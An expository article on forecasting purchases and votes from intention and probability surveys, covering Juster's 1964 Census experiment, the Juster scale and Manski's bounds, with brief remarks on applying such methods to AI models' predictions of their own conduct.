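# Forecasting behaviour from purchase and voting intention surveys, and whether the methods apply to AI

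## What intention surveys ask and how the answers become forecasts

An intention survey asks people what they are going to do, most often whether they will buy something or how they will vote. Manufacturers use the answers to set production, economists to judge whether households are about to spend, and pollsters to estimate turnout and vote shares. Because the purchase or vote follows within months, researchers can check the answers against it, and they have done so since the 1940s. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviewed some sixty years of research on purchase intentions and concluded that they predict sales, but imperfectly.

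The Federal Reserve sponsored the first systematic survey of household buying plans in 1945, to find out whether Americans would rush to spend their large holdings of war bonds on cars and appliances. The psychologist George Katona directed the national survey at the Department of Agriculture. Edwards (2011) recounts in *Observing Attitudes, Intentions and Expectations (1945-1973)* that Katona and two colleagues then founded the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan and took the survey with them. ICPSR's *Survey of Consumer Finances Series* dates the annual surveys from 1946 through 1971. The Federal Reserve at first cared only about the financial figures, and asked for the buying intentions after Katona had successfully challenged forecasts of a serious recession in 1949. The Census Bureau began its own survey of buying intentions in 1959. It switched to asking for probabilities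 in 1966, following an experiment by the economist F. Thomas Juster, and ended the survey in 1973 because the answers had neither signalled nor even followed the fall in new-car sales that began in late 1969. Companies continued to measure purchase intentions. Morwitz cites a 1989 paper by Jamieson and Bass in which 70 to 90 per cent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used them.

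Researchers now ask AI models the same kind of question, partly because some behaviours cannot be tested safely. Behavioural tests also cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may meet in use, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves*. In their test, however, models' accounts of what they would do mostly described AI assistants in general.

### Three kinds of question

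Most surveys use an intention question, which asks whether the respondent plans or expects to do something and offers yes, no or a few verbal grades as answers. In the early 1960s the Census Bureau asked American families whether any member expected to buy a car in the next six months. The possible answers were a definite yes, two kinds of "maybe", "don't know" and no. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) gives this wording and several others. In autumn 2008 the New York Times and CBS News asked people whether they would definitely vote, probably vote, probably not vote or definitely not vote. Respondents who answer yes are called intenders, and those who answer no are called non-intenders. When answers are graded, the analyst has to decide which ones count as intending. Theil and Kosobud, two economists who worked on the Census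 data, counted even the maybes as intenders.

A probability question asks for the chance as a number. Armstrong and colleagues give an example for buying: "What is the probability that you will buy a car?" For voting, Delavande and Manski (2010), in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, asked members of an American internet panel: "What is the percent chance that you will vote in this year's presidential election?" They first gave respondents a short guide to the scale, in which 2 or 5 per cent might mean almost no chance and 45 or 55 per cent a pretty even chance. In the wave that Delavande and Manski examined most closely, more than 99 per cent of the people who took the survey answered the probability questions, although survey researchers had long assumed that ordinary people could not or would not answer them.

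In a forced-choice question, the interviewer asks what respondents would choose if they had to decide now. The Times and CBS, for example, asked people whether they would vote for Barack Obama or John McCain if the election were that day. Similarly, a researcher might show a customer two cars and ask which one they would take if they had to sign on the spot. The answer shows which option the person prefers, but not whether the customer will buy a car or the voter will turn out.

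Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer more than one might expect. Juster gave his own summer as an example in *The Logic of a Probability Survey* (1966). He had no present plans to take his family on a vacation trip, but thought it very likely that he would. If asked whether he "expected" to go, he would probably say yes. If asked whether he "intended" to go, he would say he didn't know, and if asked whether he "planned" to go, he would say no. The answers to these three questions depend on what each respondent takes the verb to mean. Only a question about his chances would produce the useful answer, something like nine out of ten.

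### From answers to a number

The crudest forecast counts the yes answers. If 10 per cent of a sample say they will buy, the forecaster expects 10 per cent of the population to buy. If respondents have given probabilities, the forecaster can average them instead. Answers on a verbal scale can also be averaged once each point on the scale has a value between 0 and 1. For elections, the forecaster multiplies each respondent's chance of voting by their chance of choosing a given candidate if they vote. For example, a woman who reports a 75 per cent chance of voting, and a 60 per cent chance of choosing Obama if she does, has a 45 per cent chance of voting for him. Adding these products across the sample gives his expected vote.

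A more cautious forecaster weights each answer by how often people who gave it in the past went on to buy. If 40 per cent of last year's "probably" respondents bought, each "probably" this year counts as 0.4 of a sale. Raw counts and averages often overstate or understate sales, as Armstrong and colleagues note, and these conversion rates correct for respondents' habitual exaggeration or modesty. This works only if the rates hold steady from one period to the next and somebody recorded the earlier purchases. For a new product, the forecaster has to borrow rates from similar products or industry norms.

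An example shows how far the methods can diverge even when nobody misjudges anything. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a 90 per cent chance of buying a car this year and 900 have a 5 per cent chance. An interviewer asks each of them whether they expect to buy. The 100 say yes, the 900 say no, and all of them are being honest and sensible. Counting the yes answers gives a forecast of 100 buyers. The expected number is

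100 × 0.90 + 900 × 0.05 = 90 + 45 = 135.

A third of the buyers will be people who said no. If the 1,000 people decide independently, the actual total will vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 7, so a result as low as 100 would be extremely unlikely.

Juster's *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys* (1966) contains the general formula. Let *p* be the share of intenders, *r* the purchase rate among them and *s* the purchase rate among non-intenders. The purchase rate for everyone is then

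*x* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Using the number of yes answers as the forecast means assuming that *r* is 1 and *s* is 0. The second assumption causes more error because non-intenders are so numerous in real surveys that they usually make most of the purchases. They also account for most of the change in purchases over time. Suppose that in the following year the 900 still say no, but their chance of buying rises from 5 to 8 per cent. The count stays at 100 and a forecast from last year's conversion rates stays at 135, but the expected number of buyers rises to 162. A survey could detect this increase only with a question that lets the 900 report their 8 per cent chance.

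Juster argued that people say yes when their chance of buying is high enough to make yes a better answer than no. The cutoff depends on the wording of the question and probably on the person. A yes-or-no survey therefore counts the people above an unmeasured cutoff, but doesn't measure how far above or below it they are. Many different purchase rates are consistent with the same share of yes answers, and the economist Charles Manski later worked out bounds on those rates.

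### Calibration and discrimination

Stated chances can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so about 30 per cent of the people who say 30 per cent should act. Discrimination is how well the answers separate people who will act from those who won't, whatever the average answer.

Answers can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely buyers from the rest, or the reverse. If all 1,000 people in the example said 13.5 per cent, their answers would be perfectly calibrated as a group and the forecast of 135 would be right, but a seller couldn't use them to choose which households to send a brochure. If instead the 100 likely buyers said 50 per cent and the other 900 said 1 per cent, the answers would separate the two groups as well as the true chances do, but they would add up to only 59 buyers. A forecaster with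 past records can correct the second set of answers by converting 50 per cent into 90 and 1 per cent into 5. No adjustment can pick out the likely buyers in the first set, because everyone gave the same answer.

Delavande and Manski found both qualities in their 2008 panel. In September, people who said they would "probably" vote put their chance at 73 per cent on average, and after the election 75 per cent of them reported having voted. For "probably not", the stated average and the reported rate were both 23 per cent. In the two extreme groups, the two figures were within two points of each other. For candidate choice, stated chances matched votes less closely in the middle of the scale, where the groups were small. Among voters who had given themselves a 60 to 69 per cent chance of choosing Obama if they voted, 78 per cent chose him. Among those who had said 70 to 79 per cent, all did.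 The answers still sorted people well, and those who said 10 per cent or less almost never voted for him.

### Where the errors come from

Respondents may misjudge their own chances, or misreport them. Juster suspected that some people who "definitely" plan to buy within six months mean that they will buy if everything works out, which seldom happens. Respondents can also understate their chances. In Juster's experiment, the average stated chance of buying a car was lower than the actual purchase rate. Misreporting can also distort the measure of actual behaviour, since many studies rely on respondents' own reports of what they did. Delavande and Manski cite a comparison with official records in which respondents to the American National Election Survey overstated their turnout by 7.9 to 14.2 per cent between 1964 and 1990.

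Circumstances may change after the interview. Morwitz gives the example of a household that drops its plan to buy a car because it loses an income or needs a new roof, while another household with no such plan wrecks its car and has to replace it. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, treat such changes as a problem in addition to the systematic biases in the answers. Changes that affect individual households do limited harm to a forecast for a whole population, because many of them cancel out and because sensible respondents allow for them when stating their chance of buying. An aggregate shock, such as a sudden rise in interest rates, pushes many households in the same direction. Juster conceded that in such a case even perfectly measured probabilities would give a wrong forecast, as would any other survey taken beforehand. The forecaster can only make the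 forecast conditional on the shock.

How much these two problems matter depends on the product. Armstrong and colleagues list conditions under which intentions should be useful, including that the decision is important, the respondent has a plan and can carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change the plan. Buying a car within the year meets these conditions fairly well, but buying a candy bar does not, because hardly anyone plans to buy one, though many people could say they probably will.

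The sample may also differ from the population. In the well-calibrated panel of 2008, 90 per cent of members reported voting, while national turnout was about 62 per cent. Projecting the panel's answers onto the country would therefore have overestimated turnout by about 28 points. Delavande and Manski attribute most of the gap to the panel's members being more often white, middle-aged and college-educated than the electorate, and some of it perhaps to overreporting. Even a properly drawn sample has random error. The Conference Board, an American business research group, surveyed about 3,000 households a month on their buying plans. If 5 per cent of households plan to buy a car, chance alone will typically move the monthly figure by 0.4 of a point, about the size of the changes that matter to a carmaker.

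Finally, asking people about their intentions can change what they do. Earlier experiments had found this effect on purchases, so when a study interviews people and then records what they bought, their answers may look accurate partly because giving them altered the behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues checked this for subscriptions to wireless telephone service. They replaced the respondents' own purchases with sales data from a separate sample of households and from a firm that tracked the whole market, and forecasts based on intentions still beat a simple projection of past sales.

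## Juster's 1964 experiment with purchase probabilities

In July 1964 the US Census Bureau interviewed several hundred American households twice within a few days about the cars and appliances they might buy. The first interview used the Bureau's usual questions about buying intentions. In the second, respondents gave their chance of buying each item by choosing a point from 0 to 10 on a card. Interviewers returned in late January 1965 to ask what the households had bought. Juster, then at the National Bureau of Economic Research, had designed the experiment with Census staff to test his explanation for why intention surveys had forecast poorly. The American carmakers' trade association helped pay for the work (Juster 1966, *Introduction and Summary*).

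### Intentions as disguised probabilities

Juster regarded "I intend to buy" as an implicit probability statement, meaning only that the speaker puts the chance of buying above their own cutoff. In *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1964), he suggested that one person who "plans" to buy a car within a year may be certain of it, while another may see only about one chance in four.

His evidence came from groups of households that had answered differently worded questions about the same product. Looser wording produced more intenders, but lower purchase rates among both intenders and non-intenders. A cutoff can explain both drops if households say yes only when their chance of buying is high enough, and looser wording lowers that threshold. Suppose that 10 households out of 100 have an 80 per cent chance of buying, 20 have a 40 per cent chance and 70 have a 10 per cent chance. If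 an interviewer asks whether they will "definitely" buy, and only the first 10 say yes, the expected purchase rate is 80 per cent among intenders and about 17 per cent among non-intenders. If the interviewer asks whether they might "possibly" buy, the 20 households in the middle say yes as well. This lowers the intenders' rate to 53 per cent, because the 20 are less likely to buy than the first 10, and the non-intenders' rate to 10 per cent, because the 20 were the likeliest buyers in that group.

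Juster considered two other explanations. The first was that people have only a rough sense of whether their chance of buying is high or low. A change of wording should then have left either the number of intenders or their purchase rate about the same, but both changed. The second was that the population consists of people who will buy, people who won't, and people for whom it depends. Answers to a survey about births expected within six months would fit this explanation, because nearly everyone who says yes has a pregnancy in the family. If purchases worked the same way, definite intenders should almost always have bought and definite non-intenders almost never, but the purchase data looked nothing like this.

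Juster thought that respondents answer an intention question by estimating their chance of buying and then deciding whether it is high enough to count as a yes. He reasoned that anyone who can make that comparison should be able to report the estimate itself, which would make the second step unnecessary. Almost all the Census interviewers who had used both kinds of question said that respondents had less trouble with the probability questions.

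An intention question also misses changes in how likely people who say no are to buy. Juster pointed out that a count of intenders can still forecast well if non-intenders' purchases happen to rise and fall with the share of people who say yes.

### The Plan-o-meter and the Detroit pilot

In *Empirical Evidence*, Juster (1966) reviewed two smaller trials that came before the 1964 experiment. The first was part of a savings survey of 97 households, with a bias towards high incomes. Interviewers asked whether the household had any plans to buy each of nine items, from a house to a kitchen range, between June and the end of the year. They then handed over a card called the "Plan-o-meter", which showed a scale from 10 to 0 with labels at only three points: "certain" at 10, "fifty-fifty" at 5 and "no plans at all" at 0.

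Almost all the answers fell on the three points of the scale that were labelled with words. According to the tables in Juster's *Appendix A* (1966), 817 of the 873 answers were zeros, 21 were fives and 5 were tens, which left 30 for the other eight points. Only 10 of the 97 households answered above zero for a car, yet the 97 bought 14 cars in the next six months. Juster did not accept this as a failure of probability questions, because the interviewers had not asked one. A family with no plan to buy but a fair chance of buying would have truthfully answered zero.

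In November 1963 James Byrnes of the Census Bureau ran a pilot with a non-random sample of 192 households in a Detroit suburb. His interviewers asked what the chances were that someone in the household would buy a given item within 6, 12 and 24 months. The card now had a description at every point. About 30 per cent of households reported some chance of buying a car within six months. The Bureau's regular survey, adjusted for the suburb's higher incomes, suggested that only about 19 per cent of households would have been intenders. Purchases followed the answers fairly well. The 11 respondents who chose 10 for a car made nine purchases in the next six months, while the 122 who chose 0 made ten.

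When the pilot asked households about buying a car within 24 months, 18.7 per cent chose 5, compared with 3.1 per cent who chose 4 and 1.0 per cent who chose 6. Juster did not believe this result, because he could see no reason why so many families should have an exactly even chance. He blamed the card, on which 5 was the only point with a number in its description ("50-50"). The descriptions of nearby points differed only in wording such as "slightly" and "somewhat" better than even, which most people seemed to find little help. Interviewers also sometimes suggested fifty-fifty to people who hesitated.

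A false peak at 5 doesn't bias the average if the true chances of the households that wrongly chose 5 are spread evenly around 0.5. But it does hide change, because if many households' chances rose from 0.3 to 0.6, most of them might still choose 5.

### The Juster scale

For the July 1964 experiment, Juster and the Census staff rewrote the card. Their version is now known as the Juster scale.

| Point | Detroit pilot, 1963 | Juster scale, 1964 |
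|---|---|---|
| 10 | Absolutely certain to buy | Certain, practically certain (99 in 100) |
| 9 | Almost certain to buy | Almost sure (9 in 10) |
| 8 | Much better than even chance | Very probable (8 in 10) |
| 7 | Somewhat better than even chance | Probable (7 in 10) |
| 6 | Slightly better than even chance | Good possibility (6 in 10) |
| 5 | About even chance (50-50) | Fairly good possibility (5 in 10) |
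| 4 | Slightly less than even chance | Fair possibility (4 in 10) |
| 3 | Somewhat less than even chance | Some possibility (3 in 10) |
| 2 | Much less than even chance | Slight possibility (2 in 10) |
| 1 | Almost no chance | Very slight possibility (1 in 10) |
| 0 | Absolutely no chance | No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100) |

Every point now had both words and odds, so 5 no longer stood out from its neighbours. The two ends no longer included the word "absolutely". Hardly anything is absolutely certain, and Juster suspected that some people in Detroit had chosen between 9 and 10 according to how literally they took the word. Interviewers also explained the scale at greater length and let respondents practise on other questions first. Then they asked, "taking everything into account", what the prospects were that a family member would buy the item.

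The peak at 5 almost disappeared. For buying a car within 24 months, 4.4 per cent of households chose 5, less than a quarter of the Detroit figure. Juster saw no sign of a peak, though the counts for cars show a slight bump, with 20 households at 5, 9 at 4 and 15 at 6. The new explanation, the practice questions and the different sample may have contributed, since they changed along with the card. But the change in wording is the most likely cause, because the peak had been at the one point whose description stood out on the old card.

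### From 800 households to 395

The Bureau drew about 800 households at random from the roughly 16,000 in its quarterly survey of buying intentions. Juster left out about a fifth of them because interviewers did not complete their second interview on time and questioned them three months later instead. That would leave about 640 households, but his tables of stated chances cover 451 and his tables of car purchases only 395, so the exclusion accounts for only part of the loss. The January follow-up missed some families that had moved. In about a quarter of the households, the two July interviews were with different members of the family, though Juster found much the same patterns in those households.

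The two sets of answers agreed only loosely. Definite intenders put their chance of buying a car within six months at .66 on average, and three of the 14 put it at zero. One or two of the intenders who answered zero had bought something in the few days between the interviews. Of the 391 households with no plan to buy a car within six months, 64 reported some chance of doing so, and 183 reported some chance of buying within 24 months. Everyone who had answered "don't know" to the intention question, about a tenth of the sample, gave a probability.

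### What happened with cars

The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was .117, but the actual purchase rate was .17, or 67 purchases by 395 households. Strikes in October and November 1964 had made new cars scarce, which should have pushed purchases below the stated chances, yet the purchase rate was about 45% higher. Juster's scoring also makes the respondents' forecasts look slightly more accurate, because it counts an answer of 0 as a chance of .025. Counting those answers as zero would lower the average to about .10.

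Respondents seemed to understate their chances of buying, giving for each period a probability that fitted a shorter one. Their six-month answers accounted for 11 per cent of the variation between households in car buying over the next six months, while their 12-month answers accounted for 18 per cent and their 24-month answers for 15 per cent. A family that said zero for six months and three in ten for a year was more likely to buy within six months than one that said zero for both. Where the 24-month answer was at least 0.4 higher than the six-month answer, Juster got the best fit by adding between 0.2 and 0.3 to the six-month answer. Conversion rates could correct this understatement if it stayed the same from year to year, but one experiment cannot show whether it does.

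The scale did find many buyers whom the intention questions had missed.

| Group of households | Car purchases | Share of all 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Six- and twelve-month intenders | 25 | 37% |
| The same, plus "don't know" | 35 | 52% |
| Six-month chance above zero | 39 | 58% |
| Twelve-month chance above zero | 49 | 73% |
| 24-month chance above zero | 59 | 88% |

The contrast between 37 and 88 per cent overstates the scale's advantage, however, because only about 15 per cent of households were intenders, whereas more than half gave a 24-month chance above zero. A group that large would include many buyers even if its members had answered at random. A fairer test is whether the scale can separate likely from unlikely buyers among people who gave the same answer to the intention questions.

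That test uses the 300 non-intenders, who made 32 of the 67 purchases. The 180 non-intenders who had given a zero chance for all three periods made 8 purchases, a rate of about 4 per cent. The other 120, who had given a chance above zero for at least one period, made 24, a rate of 20 per cent. The gap is more than four times its standard error, too large to put down to luck. Non-intenders who answered zero to the six-month question bought at a rate of 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the 12-month question and 5 per cent for the 24-month question. Some purchases by households at zero are inevitable, because an unforeseen event can only move them towards buying and a recording error can only have placed them too low.

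The scale was less useful among intenders, whose six-month answers bore little or no relation to what they bought. Their verbal grades were no better. Of the "definite" group, 42 per cent bought a car, compared with 57 per cent of the "probable" group and 50 per cent of the "maybe" group. These groups were tiny, and Juster thought the strike had kept some keen buyers from getting new cars. Answers matched purchases more closely for used cars, where supply was normal. Most of the gain in the experiment came from using the scale to sort people who had said "no" or "don't know".

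Regression analysis, which can use the whole range of answers at once, led to the same conclusion. The stated chances accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in car buying between households, and the intention answers for about 9 per cent. Once the stated chances were in the equation, the intention answers added nothing, and their F ratio, a test statistic that stays near 1 when variables have no explanatory value, fell from 9.1 to 0.8. In these data, a yes or no answer about buying a car gave the same information as the stated probability, but less precisely, which fits Manski's later proof that probabilities carry more information.

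Seventeen per cent is better than it sounds, because a household either buys or doesn't, and even perfect probabilities cannot fully account for a yes-or-no outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 have a 90 per cent chance of buying and 900 have a 5 per cent chance. The variance of their true chances is 0.065, and the variance of the purchases is 0.135 × 0.865, or 0.117. A forecaster who knew every chance exactly would account for 0.065 / 0.117, or 56 per cent, of the variation in purchases.

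### Weaker results for appliances

The experiment also covered air conditioners, clothes dryers, dishwashers, television sets, refrigerators and washing machines. So few people intended to buy any one of them that Juster had to analyse the six together. Purchase rates again rose with the stated chance. People who answered zero for an item for the next 12 months bought it within six months less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for answers of 7, 8 or 9. The stated chances again accounted for more of the variation in purchases than the intention answers.

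But among households with similar stated chances, intenders still bought more appliances than non-intenders. Adding the stated chances to the equation lowered the F ratio for intentions from 8.0 to 4.1, which was still statistically significant. Juster's claim that a probability contains all the information in an intention, and more, therefore held for cars but not for appliances.

Juster could not say why, but he suspected two causes. First, many families buy appliances when they move house, and the January interviewers had lost track of some of the movers. Families who had expected to move but stayed put remained in the sample, with high stated chances and few purchases. Second, the question may have confused families who were choosing between items. A family with eight chances in ten of buying one of four equally likely appliances should answer two in ten for each, but many people may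 have answered eight in ten for all four.

### The Census survey after 1966

An experiment covering one half-year can show which households are more likely to buy, but not whether total purchases will rise or fall, which is what a carmaker or an economist mainly wants to know. Juster himself wrote that only evidence collected over time could settle which kind of survey was better. Findings he described in *Consumer Anticipations and Models of Durable Goods Demand* (Juster 1969) gave reason to doubt that success in comparing households would carry over to predicting total purchases. In studies that compared households, buying intentions predicted purchases well and general optimism about the economy hardly at all. In several influential studies that followed national totals over time, the reverse was true.

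Sampling error was part of the explanation. Only about one household in ten says it intends to buy, and the change in that share from one survey to the next is often smaller than the error in measuring it. Juster cited a calculation that an intention survey would need about ten times as many respondents as an attitude survey to measure changes equally well.

The 1964 experiment also took place in calm conditions, apart from the strike. Households that reported unexpected changes in income or expenses bought much like the others. In his concluding remarks, Juster (1966) warned that such changes might matter far more around the peak or trough of a business cycle, when they affect many people at once.

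The Census Bureau nevertheless replaced its intention questions with probability questions in July 1966. After five quarterly surveys, Juster reported that purchase rates fluctuated without any clear pattern among households that gave a chance above zero. Among those that answered zero, purchase rates seemed to move with income and consumer attitudes, as they had among non-intenders in the old survey. The group answering zero was smaller than the old group of non-intenders, but its members' chances of buying could still change without affecting their answers.

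In the 1964 experiment, households that put their six-month chance of buying a car at zero made 28 of the 67 car purchases. If half of those 28 purchases had not happened, the total would have fallen by a fifth, but the average stated chance would not have changed. The 24-month question left much less room for this kind of error, because households that answered zero to it made only 8 of the 67 purchases.

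The Bureau ended the survey in 1973 because it had missed the slump in new-car sales. An aggregate shock could explain why the answers did not predict the slump, but people interviewed during the slump already knew about it. Changes among households that reported a zero probability of buying would account for at least some of the failure, but Juster had little evidence of such changes, and he had gathered it before the slump.

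### Later tests

The Juster scale remained in use after the federal survey ended, mostly in market research. Its design was partly a compromise, because the Bureau's regular interview lasted only about seven minutes and left no room for a longer series of questions. Juster doubted that he had found the best form. Early results from further Census tests suggested that the adjectives probably made answers less accurate than numbers alone would have, but later researchers mostly kept the card with both words and odds. The early results also suggested that middle- and lower-income families might judge their chances better after answering questions about their income, savings and existing appliances.

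New Zealanders did much of the later testing. *Full-text articles*, the index of the New Zealand journal Marketing Bulletin, lists an early paper by Day, Gan, Gendall and Esslemont, *Predicting Purchase Behaviour* (1991), and six papers with Juster's name in the title between 1994 and 2005, including work on purchase quantities, demand curves and web surveys. In *The accuracy of the Juster Scale for predicting purchase rates*, Brennan and Esslemont (1994) tested the scale on brands of everyday goods that people buy often, rather than on cars. Their estimates of each brand's market share and purchase rate were quite accurate, and they recommended asking people for their chance of buying each major brand as well as their chance of buying the product at all. The result is better than one would expect from Juster's trouble with appliances, since people seldom plan small purchases.

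Mike Brennan, who carried out several of these tests, later compiled a bibliography of the research, *The Juster Purchase Probability Scale*. He concluded that the scale had consistently outperformed other types, and he listed uses ranging from assessing advertisements to predicting votes. Parackal (2004) was more cautious in a doctoral thesis, *A Methodological Investigation of the Juster Scale*, reporting that the scale had worked in mail, telephone and internet surveys but that its accuracy varied by type of product. The two conclusions are compatible, because a scale can outperform the alternatives for every product and still be unreliable for some.

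Parackal tested whether respondents' knowledge of the product might explain some of the variation. In two internet surveys, one of Vodafone customers and one of the wider New Zealand population, some people could read additional information about mobile phones with internet access before estimating their chance of buying one. Their average answer was similar to that of people who used the scale on its own. This is some evidence against the idea that preparation improves people's judgement, but it covers only one product, and similar averages do not show that either group's answers were accurate.

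In the thesis, Parackal also returned to the problem of competing options, this time with mobile phone payment plans. A subscriber normally picks one plan, but the chances a person gives for the various plans may add up to more than 100%. Parackal compared scaling the answers down afterwards with asking respondents to divide a fixed number of points among the plans. Dividing points gave cleaner data, but the results were too mixed to show that either method was better.

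## Manski on yes-or-no intentions and percent-chance questions

Juster argued that a yes hides the respondent's probability of acting, but he did not work out how much a forecaster could learn from yes-or-no answers alone. Charles Manski took up that problem in the 1980s, when social scientists disagreed about whether to use stated intentions. Economists mostly ignored them because people so often did something else. Demographers relied on them and, when fewer women had babies than had said they would, looked for what had gone wrong. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, objected to both practices. He showed that even people who know their own chances perfectly will often act against their stated intentions, and how wide a range of outcomes is consistent with their answers.

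### The best case

People's behaviour depends partly on what they know when surveyed and partly on later events. Manski assumed that respondents know how likely each possible event is and how it would affect their behaviour, so they know the true chance that they will act. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. He also assumed that respondents regard a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad. Under these assumptions, they say yes if their chance of acting is above 1/2 and otherwise say no. Juster had not measured this cutoff.

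Manski studied the best case because it sets a limit on how much a forecaster can learn from anyone's yes-or-no answer. He did not claim that real respondents are this good.

Everyone who says yes has a chance of at least 1/2, so the average chance in that group is also at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, the average among people who say no is at most 1/2. These limits can go into Juster's formula for the overall purchase rate, *x* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the share who say yes. The rate *r* among people who say yes lies between 1/2 and 1, and the rate *s* among people who say no lies between 0 and 1/2. The overall rate is lowest when *r* is 1/2 and *s* is 0, which gives *p*/2. It is highest when *r* is 1 and *s* is 1/2, which gives *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2. Therefore

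*p*/2 ≤ *x* ≤ (1 + *p*)/2.

The upper limit is always 50 percentage points above the lower one. In the earlier example, 100 people out of 1,000 said they would buy a car, so the range runs from 5 to 55 per cent, or from 50 to 550 buyers. This range includes the expected number, 135, but also almost every figure a carmaker would want to rule out. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of *p* without narrowing the range. Dividing the sample by age or income would give each group its own range, which would be just as wide.

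This argument also applies outside shopping, for example to an economist who predicts that unemployment will rise or an AI model that predicts its own conduct. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) applied it to a Gallup question from February 2000, which asked Americans whether they would be more likely to vote for Al Gore or George W. Bush. If 60 per cent said Gore, and everyone went on to vote for one of the two men, Gore's share of the vote could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent.

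Manski's simplest example is a population in which everyone has a .51 chance of acting. All of them say yes, and about half act. A forecaster who counted the yes answers would be wrong about nearly half the population, even though every respondent gave the best answer available. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (Das, Dominitz and van Soest, 1998) gives the opposite case, in which every household in a group has a .4 chance of buying a car. They all say no, and 40 per cent buy one.

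The demographers Westoff and Ryder had treated a much smaller gap as a puzzle. In the 1970 National Fertility Survey, 40.5 per cent of women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0 per cent had one in the next five years. Westoff and Ryder suggested that the women had not foreseen how bad the times would be for raising a family. They may be right, but the gap is not evidence for it, because when 40.5 per cent say yes, the best case is consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent of the women having a child.

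Manski found a related mistake in a common statistical method, in which the researcher puts the yes-or-no answer into an equation alongside the person's other characteristics. A yes raises the predicted chance, but if a woman's age and schooling make another birth unlikely, the equation may still give her a 30 per cent chance. In the best case, a woman with a 30 per cent chance would have said no.

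### Aggregate shocks

The bounds apply to chances, but a researcher can observe only what people did. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 60 per cent chance of buying a car. They all say yes, and if their circumstances change independently, about 600 of them buy.

Now suppose that all 1,000 people have a 60 per cent chance of buying for the same reason. They will buy only if interest rates stay low, which has a 60 per cent chance. They all still say yes, and are right to, but now either all of them will buy or none will. If interest rates rise, the researcher will find a purchase rate of zero among people who said yes, even though none of them misjudged their chances.

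A researcher who wants to test whether people answer as well as Manski's ideal respondents must therefore assume that there was no aggregate shock between the survey and the behaviour. Some dependence between people is acceptable if it is weak enough for their errors to cancel in a large sample. Without this condition, a purchase rate outside the bounds could come from poor forecasting or from a shock that affected everyone. Das and colleagues point out that the test combines three assumptions: that people know their true chances, that they answer with their best prediction, and that their outcomes are independent. If the purchase rate falls outside the bounds, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test does not show which.

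### Checks against behaviour

Manski applied the test to data from a large American study of people who had been in their last year of high school in 1972. In autumn 1973 the researchers asked them whether they expected to be working, studying, serving in the armed forces or keeping house in October 1974. A year later the researchers asked the same people what they had been doing in the first week of that month. These were the results for the men.

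| Activity | Did it, among men who expected to | Did it, among men who did not expect to |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 80% | 42% |
| College courses | 67% | 6% |
| Armed forces | 67% | 1% |
| Vocational courses | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% |

Men's answers about work, college and the armed forces fit the bounds, since more than half of the men who expected to do each of these did it, and fewer than half of the others did. Women's answers about work, college and homemaking also fit, but slightly fewer than the required half of the women who expected to join the armed forces did so. The answers about vocational courses fall far outside the bounds. Only 15 per cent of the women who expected to take such a course took one. The overall figures for men also fall outside the bounds, because 17 per cent expected to take a vocational course, which implies a rate between 9 and 59 per cent, and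 5 per cent took one.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the result, because the study had about 10,000 answers to each question and the smallest group in any comparison had 158 people. Manski could not think of an aggregate shock that would explain it either. Such a shock would have had to keep people out of vocational courses while leaving the same people's answers about work and college within the bounds.

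No single cutoff below 1/2 fits all the men's answers, although young people may say they "expect" to take a course when the chance is much lower than that. If the men said yes to vocational courses whenever their chance was above some cutoff, that cutoff was at most 16 per cent. For work it was at least 42 per cent, because that share of the men who said no ended up working. The men may have used different cutoffs for different lines of the same question, but a forecaster would then have to find out the cutoff for each line. Manski deliberately offered no explanation of his own, because he thought that finding out how people answer such questions would take proper research and that a story made up afterwards to fit the results would not help.

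The fertility survey gave similarly mixed results. Of the women who said they intended to have more children, 66 per cent had at least one more, compared with 12 per cent of those who said they did not. Both figures fit the bounds. Interviewers also asked the women who wanted more children whether they intended to have the next one within two years. Of those who said yes, 41 per cent did, as did 29 per cent of those who said no. The 41 per cent is inconsistent with the best case, even though nobody can choose exactly when to conceive, because a woman who knew that her chance of having a baby in time was only 41 per cent should have answered no.

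Das and colleagues extended the method to questions with several ordered answers. They used a Dutch panel in which heads of household predicted whether their income would fall strongly, fall, stay the same, rise or rise strongly over the next year. With more than two possible answers, even ideal respondents may use different rules to choose one. One person may pick the most likely category, another the category containing the median of the possible incomes, and a third the category containing the mean. Each rule implies different bounds, so the researchers tested all three.

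People who predicted a rise in income were reasonably accurate, but those who predicted a moderate fall were too pessimistic in every year from 1984 to 1989. Over the whole period, 53 per cent of them later reported no change and only 35 per cent reported any fall. Detailed income records showed the same pattern. With the most extreme cases removed, households that had predicted a moderate fall in 1984 gained 4.5 per cent on average, or 1.9 per cent after inflation. An aggregate shock could explain one such year, but explaining the whole pattern would require unexpectedly good economic conditions several years in a row. Das and colleagues could not rule this out, though persistent pessimism seems a simpler explanation.

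### Why a percentage removes the bounds

If respondents know their chances, an interviewer can ask for them. The average of the true chances in a group is the group's expected rate, so the forecaster gets a single figure instead of the 50-point range that yes-or-no answers gave. This also works for any subgroup, including the people who would have said no.

Percent-chance questions improve most on yes-or-no questions for events that few people expect. Manski and the economist Jeff Dominitz designed the Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey. Between 1994 and early 1998, its interviewers asked American workers for the percent chance that they would lose their jobs in the next year. The average answer was 14.7 per cent and the median was 5 per cent. Three-quarters of the workers said 20 per cent or less, so nearly all of them would presumably have answered no to a yes-or-no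 question. If every worker had answered no, the bounds would have put the rate of job loss between 0 and 50 per cent.

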